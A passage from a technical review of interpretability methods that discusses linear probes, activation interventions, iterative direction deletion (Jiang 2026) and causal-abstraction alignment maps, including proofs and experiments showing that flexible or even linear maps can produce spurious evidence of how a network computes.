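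The answer changes if the researcher wants to know about the network's behaviour. Any network can be given an extra activation in one layer that is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, but has zero weight in every later layer. A linear probe that reads only this activation will separate nouns from verbs without error, although the network's output is the same as before for every input. If the researcher's initial class of networks allows such additions, the probe's success doesn't rule out any relation between inputs and outputs, so the complexity of the set of possible behaviours doesn't change.

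## Does intervening on the model's activations avoid the problem?

A researcher can test whether a network uses an activation by changing it while the network runs. If the output stays the same, the network wasn't using it.

Suppose a probe has found a direction w along which verb uses of "love" score higher than noun uses. The researcher runs the network on "they love music", subtracts a multiple of w from the activation h, and lets the remaining layers continue. If the network uses this direction, its output should change as though "love" were a noun. Such a change is evidence that a probe score can't provide, because the network's own later layers produce it. The probe's flexibility is also unlikely to explain the change, because the probe was trained on the tags without reference to the network's outputs, and subtracting a fixed vector can't do any grammatical analysis.

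Two other common interventions, deleting a direction and swapping values between inputs, are harder to interpret.

### Deleting what the probe found

Researchers delete a direction w of length 1 by replacing h with h − (h · w)w. If the network's accuracy then falls sharply, they often conclude that the network needs the property, and if accuracy hardly changes, that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion often leaves the property in the activations.

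Jiang's example has two activations that both equal the label, so h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. The network then fails if its later layers read the first activation and is unaffected if they read the second.

Jiang tested this on small networks that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones (parity), combined permutations, or counted how deeply brackets were nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the remaining activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, the transformer lost almost a third of its task accuracy, but the new probe still scored 100%.

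The proposed remedy is to repeatedly train probes and delete their directions until no linear probe beats chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions are gone. Jiang then compared the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. The last two columns show what share of its above-chance accuracy the network lost.

| Task and network | Directions deleted (average) | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, probes' directions | Loss, random directions |
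|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 97% | 0% |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |

Deleting one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations, so the earlier tests had badly understated how much these networks depended on what the probes read. But the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, lost nearly all its accuracy while a new probe still scored 86%. The same pattern makes single-direction deletion inconclusive. The result shows that the LSTM needs the deleted directions, but not that it fails because the information is missing.

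One run had the opposite result. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from the last layer of a Mamba network, a new probe scored 51% on parity, yet the network still solved the task. If the network's output head is linear, a linear probe should be able to copy it, so the new probe may have failed because of poor training. A deletion test therefore depends on the probe much as a decoding test does. It also covers only linear probes, and a nonlinear one might still recover the property.

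### Swapping one value between inputs

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher changes a variable in the algorithm and its supposed counterpart in the network, then checks whether the outputs still agree.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use two-digit addition as an example. The hypothesised algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and has a carry variable that is 1 when the ones digits sum to more than 9. The test has four steps:

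1. Run the network on a base problem, 27 + 64, where the carry is 1, and a source problem, 18 + 11, where it is 0. Save the activation vector from the same layer and position in each.
2. Apply an alignment map φ to both vectors. This is an invertible function that turns a vector into an equally long list of new variables, one of which is supposed to be the carry.
3. Replace the base problem's carry variable with the source problem's, and leave the others alone.
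4. Use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation vector, and let the network continue from it.

The algorithm predicts 81, because removing the carried ten from 91 leaves 81. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) follows the usual interpretation that a high value means the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

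The researcher has to find the map φ, usually a rotation, by training. Distributed alignment search freezes the network and adjusts φ until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The map is a trained model, like a probe, so a flexible map may succeed through its own learning. It is also trained on the same outputs that later serve as evidence, unlike the probe direction in the "love" example.

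### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
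- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that come from real inputs. The central idea of the proof has three steps:

1. Countably many inputs produce countably many activation vectors, but there are uncountably many real numbers. So φ can choose its new variables such that each one, by itself, identifies the whole input.
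2. A swap combines a variable that identifies the source with others that identify the base. This combination never occurs in a normal run, so φ⁻¹ is free to send it anywhere unused.
3. The combination determines both inputs, and therefore the algorithm's answer. φ⁻¹ sends it to an activation vector that makes the network give that answer. There are uncountably many such vectors, so every combination can have its own.

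In the addition example, the map could identify both problems, compute the answer the algorithm would give, 81, and supply a vector that makes the network output 81. The network would not need a carry variable for this to work. This is the lossless-encoding argument with the alignment map in place of the probe.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map or that the map will work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues tested both. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" when the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy for two plausible algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the variables were in earlier layers. With reversible neural networks as maps, accuracy was near its maximum in every layer. Even on untrained networks, where guessing would score about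 50%, accuracy exceeded 80% with the most complex maps.

The other task was indirect object identification. After reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, a language model should answer "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. On randomly initialised Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, nonlinear maps reached 100% at every size. These models don't solve the task, so they fail the theorem's fifth condition, but the maps can still score 100% because they only have to produce the right answer after a swap.

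Simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, even though the largest model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. One-layer and two-layer maps reached 100% later, and linear maps came close only on the fully trained model. The complexity of the map needed therefore seems to provide information that accuracy alone does not. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see this as support for linear representations but could not justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

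In these experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, the maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained one, the nonlinear map still reached 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. Their main discussion describes a general failure on new names, but the detailed results show it only for the untrained model. The map for that model had probably learned facts about particular names, much as a probe on a control task stores a table of words. Testing on new names is a useful safeguard, but a map could still pass by learning a general rule that the network doesn't use.

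### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* shows that even linear maps can mislead, so allowing only those does not solve the problem. Its hypothetical example is a language model with an added neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and that has no connection to later layers. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

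Let g be the value of the gender neuron and v the position along the verb direction, where negative values give singular verbs. A sentence about one man might have g = −1 and v = −1. We can define new variables z₁ = g and z₂ = v − g, so that v = z₁ + z₂. The man's sentence then has z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0. Replacing z₁ with +1, the value from a sentence about a woman, changes v to +1 and makes the verb plural. The test suggests that gender controls verb number, although only the map from g and v to z₁ and z₂ connects them.

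*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments on Pythia-1B, maps only slightly more flexible than rotations made gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

The same kind of map also aligned the carry variable with two dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations had failed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of these dimensions, but the answer changed by ten along the other. Deleting both dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly depended on them. By Jiang's argument, this doesn't show that the model adds without a carry, since the carry may also be encoded in other directions. The paper acknowledges that the model may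 encode it nonlinearly.

Rotations sometimes fail, which makes their successes more informative. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), for two versions of a model, swaps based on trained rotations gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out addition problems. But a failure could mean that the carry is absent, that the model encodes it nonlinearly, or that training didn't find the right rotation.

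In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare networks without choosing an algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then test whether the variants' representations are as similar across two networks as within each one. On indirect object identification, average similarity on their scale was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The method can show that two networks probably work alike, but it can't identify the algorithm they use.

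### Measuring the flexibility of an alignment map

Sutter and colleagues compare their dilemma with the debate about probes and mention the same remedies, including control tasks, which Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already applied to causal abstraction. The capacity measures below were derived for this report by adapting the earlier definitions.

Suppose we have n pairs, each with a base input bᵢ and a source input sᵢ, and two possible answers. Let g_φ(bᵢ, sᵢ) be +1 if the network gives the first answer after the swap and −1 if it gives the second. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class of alignment maps then has the same formula as for probes, with g_φ(bᵢ, sᵢ) in place of f(hᵢ). A researcher can estimate it by training the usual kind of map on answers chosen by coin flips. Under the theorem's first three conditions, unrestricted maps have a complexity of 1 on any set of distinct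 pairs whose base and source differ, because φ⁻¹ can produce random answers as easily as an algorithm's answers. For restricted maps, the complexity depends on the network's later layers as well as on the map and the representation.

One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments comes close to this measurement. For an algorithm that copies the first vector in the equality task, a reversible map fitted over 99% of 1,000 training swaps but no more than 55% of 1.28 million. This wasn't a random-label fit, since the target answers followed a rule, but it shows how strongly the result can depend on sample size. The number of pairs can also exaggerate the amount of evidence, because a thousand sentences form 999,000 ordered pairs but at most 500 pairs that have no sentence in common.

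Measuring restrictiveness here would require made-up algorithms instead of coin-flip labels. When two numbers are added, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry. A researcher could pick 45 pairs at random, call them a "carry", and train a map so that swapping this made-up variable changes the answer by ten. If maps for many such variables did nearly as well on held-out problems as the map for the real carry, success with the real carry would be weak evidence about the network.

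Even if the maps failed on the random variables, the real carry could still be an artefact of the map. This is because a map that joins unrelated directions needs one direction that separates the inputs, and the real carry may be easier to decode than a random set of digit combinations. The made-up algorithms should therefore vary the effect as well as the variable. *Parasite Features* reports that maps can also use the carry direction to shift answers by amounts other than ten. If a map can do this as easily as it shifts answers by ten, its success with ten is little evidence that the network itself uses the carry to add ten.
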